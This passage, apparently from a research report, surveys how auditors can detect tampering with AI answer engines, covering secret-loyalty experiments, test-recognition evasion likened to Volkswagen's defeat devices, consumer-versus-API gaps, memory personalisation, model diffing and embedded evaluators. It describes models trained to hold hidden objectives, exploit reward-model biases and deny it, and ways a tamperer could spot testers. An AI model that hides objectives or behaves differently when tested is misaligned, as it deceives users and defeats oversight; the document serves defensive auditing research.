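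Lamerton and Roger collected 30 answers for each technique, model and level. Zero detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10%, but the result was the same for every technique and model at the first three levels. Even auditors who knew when the loyalty would appear did not find it without the beneficiary's name.

Direct questioning can also produce false confessions, because models under pressure may invent a secret loyalty. Across all audits with fixed techniques, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers who read them confirmed only 71. After this check, the unaltered models had no detections at any level.

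The researchers also used Petri, a program in which one AI model questions another and adapts to its replies. At the first three levels, Petri could not reliably tell altered models from unaltered ones. At level 5, the three main models showed the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of conversations, but the smallest unaltered model also gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations. Without an unaltered copy for comparison, an auditor could easily have mistaken an unaltered model for an altered one.

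Matched comparisons gave better evidence. When the researchers repeated the level 5 audit with fixed techniques on one model, 18% of answers showed the loyalty for the true beneficiary, compared with 4 to 8% for four other politicians. They found no meaningful difference in a Petri audit that used the names but not the circumstances. An auditor could in principle test every plausible combination of beneficiary and circumstance, but this could take a very large number of conversations. For example, testing 50 possible beneficiaries in 40 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 40,000 conversations.

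Screening the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each of several datasets were. Across three datasets with successively smaller shares of planted examples, these examples made up five of the seven conversations rated most concerning, then three of five, then one of three. These counts are tiny, but one genuine find can be enough to start an investigation. The researchers warn that subtler examples might escape screening. Screening also requires the provider's data, which only auditors with special access can see.

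These results are more discouraging for detecting narrow loyalties than for detecting tampering in general. The models' loyalty appeared only when a user already held extreme views and wanted to act on them in the politician's favour, so almost no ordinary question would have revealed it. An engine that slanted every answer about a politician should be easier to find, especially with matched pairs, because the tampering would affect a far larger share of questions. Lamerton and Roger did not test that case, and their models, at 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, were small by the standards of leading engines.

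### Volkswagen and the recognition of tests

Canary queries fail if a system behaves well only for testers, as some Volkswagen cars did for years. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

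Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's explanation of how the software recognised a test. It used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These readings revealed the official test because it followed a fixed procedure.

The researchers who exposed the problem were not looking for cheating. In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, invited proposals for testing diesel cars sold in the United States. It hoped to show European lawmakers that low emissions were feasible, according to CAFEE (2019), the engine research centre at West Virginia University that did the testing.

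*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three cars fitted with portable instruments and driven on five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third met the limit except on a hilly route. But when the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested the two worst cars in its laboratory, both passed, with about half the permitted emissions or less.

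Thompson and colleagues had already ruled out some ordinary explanations. None of the cars had a fault warning, and all the road tests began with a warm engine, so the extra pollution normal from a cold engine could not explain the high emissions. The third car met the limit on most roads, which showed that a diesel could do so. The report identified the cars only by letters, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two high emitters were Volkswagens.

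Road tests could also miss the cheating. One of the two Volkswagens stayed below the emissions limit on flat stretches of highway with the cruise control on, so a tester who had driven it only there would have cleared it.

The measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. According to CAFEE, Volkswagen's engineers made their admission on 3 September 2015, more than 15 months after the report. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* announced the official accusations later that month. Daly and Krisher (2015) reported for the Associated Press that the software had fooled the EPA for seven years.

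On 25 September, EPA (2015) wrote to car manufacturers that it might now test any vehicle under conditions the vehicle could meet in normal use, and warned that the extra tests could take longer and add mileage to the cars. Less than six weeks later, the agency accused Volkswagen of using a second device, in its larger diesel engines. The timing suggests that the new tests helped, though the agency does not credit them in its timeline.

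An AI provider could detect testers more easily than a car's software could detect an emissions test, because every question passes through the provider's computers. A new account with no history, an internet address in a data centre, questions at exact ten-minute intervals or the wording of a published test could all reveal a tester. A tamperer could then leave the answers to that tester unaltered. There is no public evidence that anyone did this in the Grok or America.gov cases.

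A difference between tests and ordinary use can also be innocent. Convovo found, for example, that the consumer apps were more cautious than the developer interfaces, and providers may have good reasons for that gap. The tester therefore has to ask for an explanation before treating a difference as evidence of cheating.

Testers exposed Volkswagen by comparing the same cars in two settings. A tester can do the same with an answer engine by asking about fluoride under conditions that are obviously artificial and under conditions that look like ordinary use. At first, the wording should be identical and only the account and timing should differ, because a change of wording can also alter the answers of an engine that hasn't been tampered with.

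### Making tests harder to recognise

Keeping the questions secret prevents a tamperer from preparing for them. But the provider sees each question once the tester sends it, so secrecy fully protects a question only until its first use. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions were fair. The tester can partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list beforehand. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but it changes if the file does. When the tester releases the questions after the vote, anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the original ones.

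Replacing the questions regularly makes old ones less useful to a tamperer, but it also makes results harder to compare over time, because the new questions may themselves lead to different answers. One solution is to write 1,200 questions at the start and divide them at random into 12 monthly sets, so that the sets differ only by chance. The tester will still usually need more answers than with repeated questions.

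Repeating a few questions every month also helps. If their answers stay the same while answers to new questions on the same subject shift, someone may be exempting the repeated questions from tampering.

Google's engineers made their searches look ordinary by working from home with standard software, although the search terms were bizarre. Accounts used to test an answer engine need plausible histories, locations and hours of use to look ordinary. If each account can send 50 questions a day, asking 3,000 in one day takes 60 accounts. Automating the accounts may break the provider's terms of use, but using people costs more than using scripts. An engine with memory may also adapt its answers to each account's history, which adds variation. Researchers can avoid creating artificial histories by recruiting real users to ask the questions from their own accounts.

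Testers can also disguise canary queries by wording them naturally. "Is fluoridated water safe? Answer yes or no" looks like a test. A parent would be more likely to write that the town is voting next week, that they have a toddler, and that they don't know what to believe. The longer answer to a message like this is more realistic but harder to score, and it may vary more between attempts. If the standard deviation of the slant scores rises from 20 points to 30, the tester needs 2.25 times as many answers for the same precision.

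A tamperer who skews only one in ten of the affected answers makes each canary less likely to catch the change, but also loses about nine tenths of the influence. In the earlier example of a million undecided voters, the tamperer would gain about 2,000 votes instead of 20,000. Limiting the skew to one town loses no influence if only that town is voting. To detect a local skew, at least some of the test accounts would have to look like they belong to residents of that town.

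## Measuring the answers that real users receive

A tester can find out what the answer engine tells a town's residents about fluoride by collecting answers from the residents' own accounts. Many of the large studies described so far used developer interfaces instead, because a script can send thousands of questions through one quickly and cheaply. But a developer interface usually leaves out the consumer product's system prompt, search tools, output filters and notes about the user, so someone could tamper with any of these without changing the answers the script collects.

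Companies can also use the difference to dismiss an unwelcome result. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* quotes Meta's response to a 2024 election test of Llama 2. Meta said the model was "not what the public would use" and that when it tried the same prompts on its consumer assistant, most answers referred people to state election authorities. OpenAI raised a similar objection to Convovo's study of voting recommendations. These objections are reasonable, but outsiders can check them only by testing the consumer product.

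### How far the two differ

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Between March and May 2026, they sent each question to the website and the developer interface within seconds of each other, and repeated this five times. They used new accounts, started every question in a new chat, and turned off memory and, where possible, web search.

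The models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the developer interface than on the websites. They were also slightly more consistent, with repeated attempts at a question agreeing 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the websites. Some score gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher through the developer interface on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. The seven systems also ranked in noticeably different orders on the two interfaces, with an average correlation of 0.52.

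The researchers then added publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts to their developer requests. This made the answers about as inconsistent as those on the websites, but the average absolute accuracy gap fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies do not confirm that both services run exactly the same model. Still, a tester evidently can't recreate the consumer product just by adding these copies.

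The cited sources differ too. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues sent 117 real shopping questions, three times each, to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, their developer interfaces and Google's AI Overviews. The 1,755 requests produced 1,536 answers. They measured the overlap between two answers as the number of sites that both cite, divided by the number that either cites. Two answers that cite three sites each and share one have an overlap of one in five, or 20%.

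The website and the developer interface overlapped by 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Repeated answers from the same website also overlapped little, by 26.0% for ChatGPT and 29.8% for Gemini. But the repeats were typically about two hours apart, while the paired requests to the website and the interface were less than a second apart, so changes in the search results can't easily explain why the pairs overlapped less. Gemini's developer interface was also 44 percentage points more likely than its website to cite YouTube, and 29 points more likely to cite Reddit. The models may also have differed, since ChatGPT's website does not tell logged-out visitors which model they are using.

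The Decoder reports a similar result for news. Researchers in Hamburg collected more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers over five weeks and found that the developer interface relied more on encyclopedias and niche sites than the website did, unless the question asked for varied sources. A tester who checked only the developer interface could therefore miss a newspaper's exclusion from the website's answers, or report an exclusion that the website's users had never experienced.

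Longer conversations can diverge even more. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds to a user who is slipping into delusion. They compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, each on the website and through the developer interface, running 14 conversations of 20 turns in each of the four settings. Another AI model played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into the website by hand. Two assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

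GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the developer interface as on the website. GPT-5 showed more on the website, but the difference was smaller. OpenAI had offered both developer versions specifically so that outsiders could evaluate the models in ChatGPT. The exact ratios are uncertain because the sample was small and the human graders agreed only moderately, but the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used.

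The direction of the gap depends on the model, so a tester can't apply a standard correction to results from the developer interface. Even a correction for a single model may soon be out of date. In August 2025 the developer version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful, but by October, under the same name, it showed far more helpful behaviour than harmful.

### Answers that depend on the user

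Testing the consumer product from a new account removes some of these problems, but an account with no history is unusual. CyberScoop reports that Google's switch from written summaries to links, which interrupted the States United election study, applied to election questions in incognito mode. That does not establish what signed-in users received.

Signed-in users also have histories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT's memory held about 80 real users and found that the system had created 96% of the notes without a user request. According to the Algorithms+Elections Project, switching memory off does not make all accounts alike, because the model often still has access to the user's name, approximate location and usage data.

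Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same prompts into their own accounts. When asked for company recommendations, the models included Tesla in 93% of answers through the developer interfaces but in 35% of answers in the real accounts. Personal history can't explain all of this gap, since the consumer products also had different instructions and tools, but a tester who relied on the developer interfaces would have badly misjudged what users saw.

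Personalisation adds variation and also gives users an innocent explanation for any difference they notice. If two neighbours get opposite advice on fluoride, they may well assume that the engine used information it had stored about each of them.

A tamperer who targets a small group can escape detection even by a good sample of real users. Suppose the tampering affects 1% of an engine's users. A random panel of 160 users would include one or two of them on average, but it would have a 20% chance of including none.

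### The Princeton field audit

Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project measured the effect of memory in real ChatGPT accounts. It recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this with ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote.

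The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, received the four answers in random order and were not told which had used memory. They rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

Asking twice in each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from chance. If P₁ and P₂ are the ratings with memory on, and T₁ and T₂ are the ratings with it off, then:

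Memory effect = average of the four gaps |Pᵢ − Tⱼ| − average of |P₁ − P₂| and |T₁ − T₂|

For example, suppose the scores are +1 and 0 for the two answers with memory, and −1 and −2 for the two without it. The four gaps between settings are 2, 3, 1 and 2, which average 2. The gap within each setting is 1. The memory effect is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 point.

The actual effect was much smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Chance alone would produce an effect that large less than once in 1,000 tries. Memory also moved answers by 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, but the evidence for this is weaker, with less than a one in 20 probability of an effect that large arising by chance.

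The slant was rarely obvious. Only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote endorsed a candidate outright. Both came with memory on, which would happen a quarter of the time even if memory made no difference. In one published example, about a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. More often, answers differed in emphasis. Answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to an extract from the Algorithms+Elections Project's post.

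The project calls these results preliminary and says the numbers may change. Participants could also hide any part of an answer before sharing it. This was a sensible privacy protection, but it may have removed some of the most personal passages and made the effect look smaller than it was.

### Adapting the design to find tampering

The Princeton audit measures personalisation, and nothing in it suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the slant. The slant may arise because the model has notes on what a user cares about and emphasises those subjects. Comparing answers with memory on and off would also miss most tampering. If OpenAI had added a sentence favouring one party to every conversation, the sentence would have affected both sets of answers, and subtracting one set from the other would have largely removed its effect.

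The direction of the shift could reveal some kinds of targeting. Judging by the Princeton results, ordinary personalisation moves the answers that Democrats and Republicans receive towards their own party. If switching memory on moved both groups' answers towards the Republicans, a tendency to please users would not explain the shift.

To detect other kinds of targeting, the tester needs a baseline and a comparison group. In an invented example, one town is about to vote on fluoride and a similar town nearby is not. Volunteers in both towns ask the answer engine about the vote in the same words, a month before it and again in the final week. The answers they receive are scored from −100 (against fluoride) to +100 (in favour).

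| Volunteers | Memory | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town that is voting | On | +15 | −5 | −20 |
| Town that is voting | Off | +14 | −4 | −18 |
| Town nearby | On | +13 | +10 | −3 |
| Town nearby | Off | +14 | +12 | −2 |

The answers in the voting town moved 17 points further than those in the other town with memory on, and 16 points further with it off. Memory therefore makes little difference, and the tester should look for something else that separates the two groups, such as location. The cause could still be innocent, since the engine may show local people more local news and the local paper may have turned against fluoride. The tester can check this by comparing the pages the answers cite and by having some volunteers repeat the question with web search off.

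The number of volunteers matters more than the number of answers, because answers from one account share the same history. If the change varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 16/d² rule gives about 40 volunteers per town to detect a 16-point difference and 400 to detect a five-point difference. Volunteers should also spread their questions out so the provider is less likely to recognise the test.

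### Ways of collecting the answers

Researchers can pay volunteers to ask set questions, collect conversations that people have already had, or create test accounts with invented profiles.

| Method | Privacy | Cost | Representativeness | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' accounts | Answers can reveal details from past conversations, but volunteers can check them first | Payment for each person's time | Real users, but only those willing to take part | 160 to 800 people in the studies above, with few questions each |
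| Donated chat logs | Greatest risk, because logs contain whatever people have confided | Cheap to collect, but expensive to clean and match | Real questions, from people willing to share them | From dozens of donors to public collections of about a million conversations |
| Test accounts | No real person's data | Subscriptions and staff time | Only as realistic as the profiles | Few accounts, with many questions each |

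Volunteers give the most direct evidence, but they lose patience. Wang, Ho and Koyejo paid participants $12 an hour and limited their survey to 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer ones. At that rate, a panel of 160 people who each spent an hour a week would cost about $100,000 a year. Payment doesn't make volunteers typical of all users, and people who distrust researchers may be unwilling to install a browser extension that can read their chats.

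Unlike the other two methods, donated logs can supply a baseline after the fact. If residents suspect in the last week of a campaign that an engine's answers have become biased against fluoride, some may still have its answers from a month earlier. Comparable questions are hard to find, however. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched two large public collections for requests for shopping advice and confirmed only 2,528, although their filter was strict and probably missed others. They also warn that the people in these collections are unusually interested in technology. Questions about a single town's vote might not appear at all, so researchers would have to ask its residents for their logs.

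Logs pose a considerable privacy risk. Of the ChatGPT notes that Zannettou examined, 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. Removing names would not make this material anonymous, because a job, an illness and a home town can together identify someone.

Test accounts avoid this risk and let the tester change one detail at a time. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), for example, gave ChatGPT invented political leanings through its memory and custom instructions. But invented profiles may exaggerate how much answers vary. Wang, Ho and Koyejo found that answers tended to vary more than those from real accounts when they simulated users by giving a model short descriptions, but varied less when they used samples of other people's past conversations instead. Running the accounts is also slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues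 limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the services or triggering their defences against bots. At that pace, 3,000 questions take 60 hours.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a stored note by building their own assistant. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, used open-source software to run 3,000 trials of six models, asking about the midterms while keeping the search results fixed and changing only the user's notes. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three sources by 33 to 39 points. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media shifted citations to the political right and increased the use of sources that spread misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points.

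Because Hagar controlled the software, these experiments can't show whether a commercial provider has tampered with its engine. But they give testers a reason to check volunteers' notes before accusing anyone, since one sentence in an account's memory can substantially change the sources. They also suggest that a preference in the memory settings that the volunteer never expressed could be a planted note. A volunteer who finds one should save a dated copy before deleting it.

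## What outside auditors can find with more access

Volunteers can show that an engine's answers about fluoride have changed in one town and not in the next, but they can't inspect the system prompt or the model to find out why. An auditor with access from the provider may be able to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The table applies them to answer engines, with a separate row for fine-tuning because some companies let customers train a model further without showing them its weights.

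| Access | What the auditor gets | Tampering it can expose | Tampering it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and answers | A strong or frequent slant | Backdoors, narrow loyalties and the cause of any change |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as log probabilities | Small changes to the weights, if there is a baseline | The direction of the slant and who it serves |
| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further | Possibly, behaviour that earlier training has suppressed | Anything outside the model |
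| White-box | Weights and internal activity | A slant or loyalty trained into the model | Hidden instructions, blocked sources and output filters |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal documents and staff | Poisoned data, altered prompts, rules about sources, and orders to make a change | Whatever the company withholds or never recorded |

The access an auditor needs depends on where the tampering is. The February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk and Trump was one sentence in Grok's system prompt. An auditor with only the model's weights would have found nothing wrong, while anyone with the prompt's version history could have found the sentence in minutes. If someone trains the same preference into the weights instead, the prompt's version history is useless and the auditor needs the model or its training data.

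### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't audit a system rigorously if they can only ask it questions and read its answers. There are too many possible questions to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and none of the ones they choose may trigger a backdoor. They also can't study the parts of a system separately. If an engine stops answering questions about fluoride, they can't tell whether the model or an output filter is responsible. Casper and colleagues add that a company can prepare for known test questions, and that a model's explanations of its own answers are often unreliable.

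An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to the input would alter the output, and use that to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activations directly, which may expose a backdoor that no ordinary question would trigger.

One of their examples, testing whether a model panders to users who say they are conservative or liberal, is close to political tampering. Comparing the model's answers to the two groups can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If a program that reads the model's internal activity cannot tell which kind of user is present, that is stronger evidence that the model treats both alike. If the program can tell, the model isn't necessarily pandering, since it may represent a user's politics without acting on them. A capable model will probably represent politics that users state outright, so this test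 is unlikely to clear an engine very often.

Companies object that auditors could leak a model or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues quote Google's claim, made in 2021 while it was lobbying on the EU's AI Act, that there will always be better methods of checking a system than access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated, and suggest three kinds of protection:

- Auditors can work through a remote interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the weights. A variant gives them a mock model and mock data on which to develop tests, which the company then runs on the real ones.
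- They can work at the company's offices on its equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites in much this way.
- They can accept legal duties of confidentiality and independence, as financial auditors do.

The remote interface is the least settled of these. Some calculations reveal enough about the weights for someone to reconstruct them, so somebody has to rule on disputed requests. The risk that auditors will leak what they learn is easier to assess, because it can be compared with the risk from employees. AI companies constantly hire one another's researchers, who take what they know with them, and Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater risk than auditors.

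*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access, and measure how the system behaves in practice. But they measure that behavior only if the auditor gets the same answers as ordinary users. The two positions are compatible, since neither implies that black-box tests can find everything. Neither settles how much an auditor gains from seeing inside the model, which experiments with planted objectives have begun to measure.

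### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They planted an objective in a model and asked four teams to work out what it was.

The objective concerned the reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training to teach it to produce high-scoring answers. Reward models have biases. One might give extra marks to any answer that ends with a proverb. According to United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, the researchers trained the language model on invented documents describing such biases and encouraged it to exploit them. The language model then tried to get high scores from the reward model even where that did not serve the user. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

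Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth team could only send questions through a developer interface and did not identify it.

The successful teams relied on sparse autoencoders, secondary programs that break a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. The teams looked at which features were active when the model behaved oddly, and these led them to the invented documents about reward model biases. In some cases, searching the training data by meaning worked about as well and didn't require looking inside the model. The researchers also found that the model was more likely to reveal the objective when it wrote the user's side of a conversation than when it wrote its own.

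The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* concludes that auditors succeeded only with access to weights and training data. The result fits that reading, but there were only four teams. Even if access made no difference, the one team that failed would have been the team with the least access a quarter of the time. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the data, because the three successful teams had both. The searches by meaning suggest that the data contributed much to their success, as it did when Lamerton and Roger screened datasets for planted examples after black-box audits had failed.

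### Automated auditors

Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so later researchers gave the job to AI agents. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and scepticism about any specific law to regulate AI. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

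The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it questioned an altered model, used one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if at least one guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many passages for the altered model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
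| A helper model sets up many conversations in which the altered model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes many opening words that the altered model must continue | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, the automated questioner that Lamerton and Roger also used | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the weights, but they do need control over the format of the input, which consumer chatbots generally don't give. They are therefore "black-box" only in a loose sense, and they contradict the auditing game less than they seem to. Someone testing ChatGPT through its website is closer to the first row.

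Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity helped the auditor on some models and hindered it on others. Among models that had learned the behaviour from documents, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those with the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on those with the stronger kind. The tool that pushed models towards honesty did worst because the models then often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

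Two of the planted behaviours resemble tampering that an answer engine's owner might want. The auditor discovered one model's slant against AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders, 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in words, and 15 when it could supply the opening words of the model's replies. In the other behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for examining the model's internals helped the auditor find this favouritism. But when the altered model wrote the user's messages, it repeatedly produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two models.

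How a tamperer trains the model matters at least as much as the auditor's tools. Auditors' average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, but only 22.2% for those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. A careful tamperer would presumably choose that combination, which needed only 6,000 conversations to plant the behaviour, half of them ordinary.

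These rates probably make the auditor look more reliable than it is. Every model in the set had a planted behaviour, so the figures don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. Even a successful run can include nine wrong guesses, so someone would have to check each guess, for example with matched pairs. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might do considerably better with the same tools, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often had good evidence but failed to use it.

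### Comparing a model before and after a change

An auditor inside a provider has the version of the model from before the suspected change, which the AuditBench agent did not have. The auditor can compare the internals of the two versions, which researchers call model diffing, and start from what changed instead of searching everything the model can do.

The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) is simple enough to write down. The auditor gives both versions the same n passages of ordinary text, unrelated to any suspected tampering, and records the internal activity of each version as a list of numbers. The average difference is:

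d = (1/n) × Σ [new(xᵢ) − old(xᵢ)]

Here new(xᵢ) and old(xᵢ) are the two versions' activity on the first few fragments of passage i. Suppose somebody has retrained the model on leaflets against fluoride. If the retraining pushes the activity slightly towards the topics of water and poisoning, regardless of the passage's subject, averaging largely cancels the differences peculiar to each passage and leaves that push in d. The auditor can then find the words closest to d, or add d to the model's activity while it writes and see which subject the text drifts towards. Sheshadri and colleagues report that an AI agent using this comparison identified the subject of the retraining significantly more accurately than one that could only ask questions.

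In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate tool that learns a single set of features for both versions and prioritises those that differ. They tried it on ten small altered models, some trained to treat false claims as true, and isolated features responsible for the new behaviour. It outperformed methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched methods that don't use them, so the added complexity may not be worth much for this purpose.

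*Diff Mining* (2026) needs less access. It compares the scores that the two versions give to every possible next fragment and looks for fragments whose scores have shifted, even on unrelated text. A provider could allow this without revealing any weights, but the auditor would need far more than the few log probabilities that developer interfaces usually return.

Real updates will be harder to interpret than these laboratory models, because each experiment changed one narrow thing, while a new release of a commercial model changes thousands. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes a related problem, which is that a feature that appears in the retrained model did not necessarily come from the retraining. One way an auditor can find out whether the text or the model produced the feature is to change them in separate steps.

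Model diffing methods also lack a common measure of success. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that one method's developers counted how many inputs with a backdoor trigger it flagged, while another's had an AI judge grade descriptions of models that had no backdoor. The two sets of figures can't be compared, and neither shows how often model diffing would catch a slant of a few points on one referendum.

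### Who has access now

Two leading companies let outside evaluators into their offices in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic moved first, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings but cannot veto a report.

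OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, each with a narrower task. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the purpose is to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The table also draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

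| Company and assessor | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risk assessments, with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can redact |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months; whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
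| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a possible later test of its monitoring | Independent; OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks from early December; the quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company |
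| OpenAI: Goodfire | Reading model internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

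Redactions have already limited what the public can learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was still allowed to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. Otherwise, readers could not have known whether METR had little evidence or Anthropic had removed it.

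None of the published scopes includes looking for answers skewed in favour of a person, party or company. Transluce comes closest because it will review how OpenAI tests for manipulation, but it may never examine what ChatGPT tells voters. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is studying, so it could investigate a slant if it found one.

Apollo's task is to check whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which excludes the most worrying case. If OpenAI's management secretly made a model favour a candidate, the model would be doing what its developer wanted and would pass. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also focuses on models that pursue goals nobody intended. That priority is sensible for people worried about losing control of AI, but it doesn't cover deliberate tampering by the owner.

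### Legal routes in Europe and the United States

The companies grant this access voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some scrutiny compulsory for online services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

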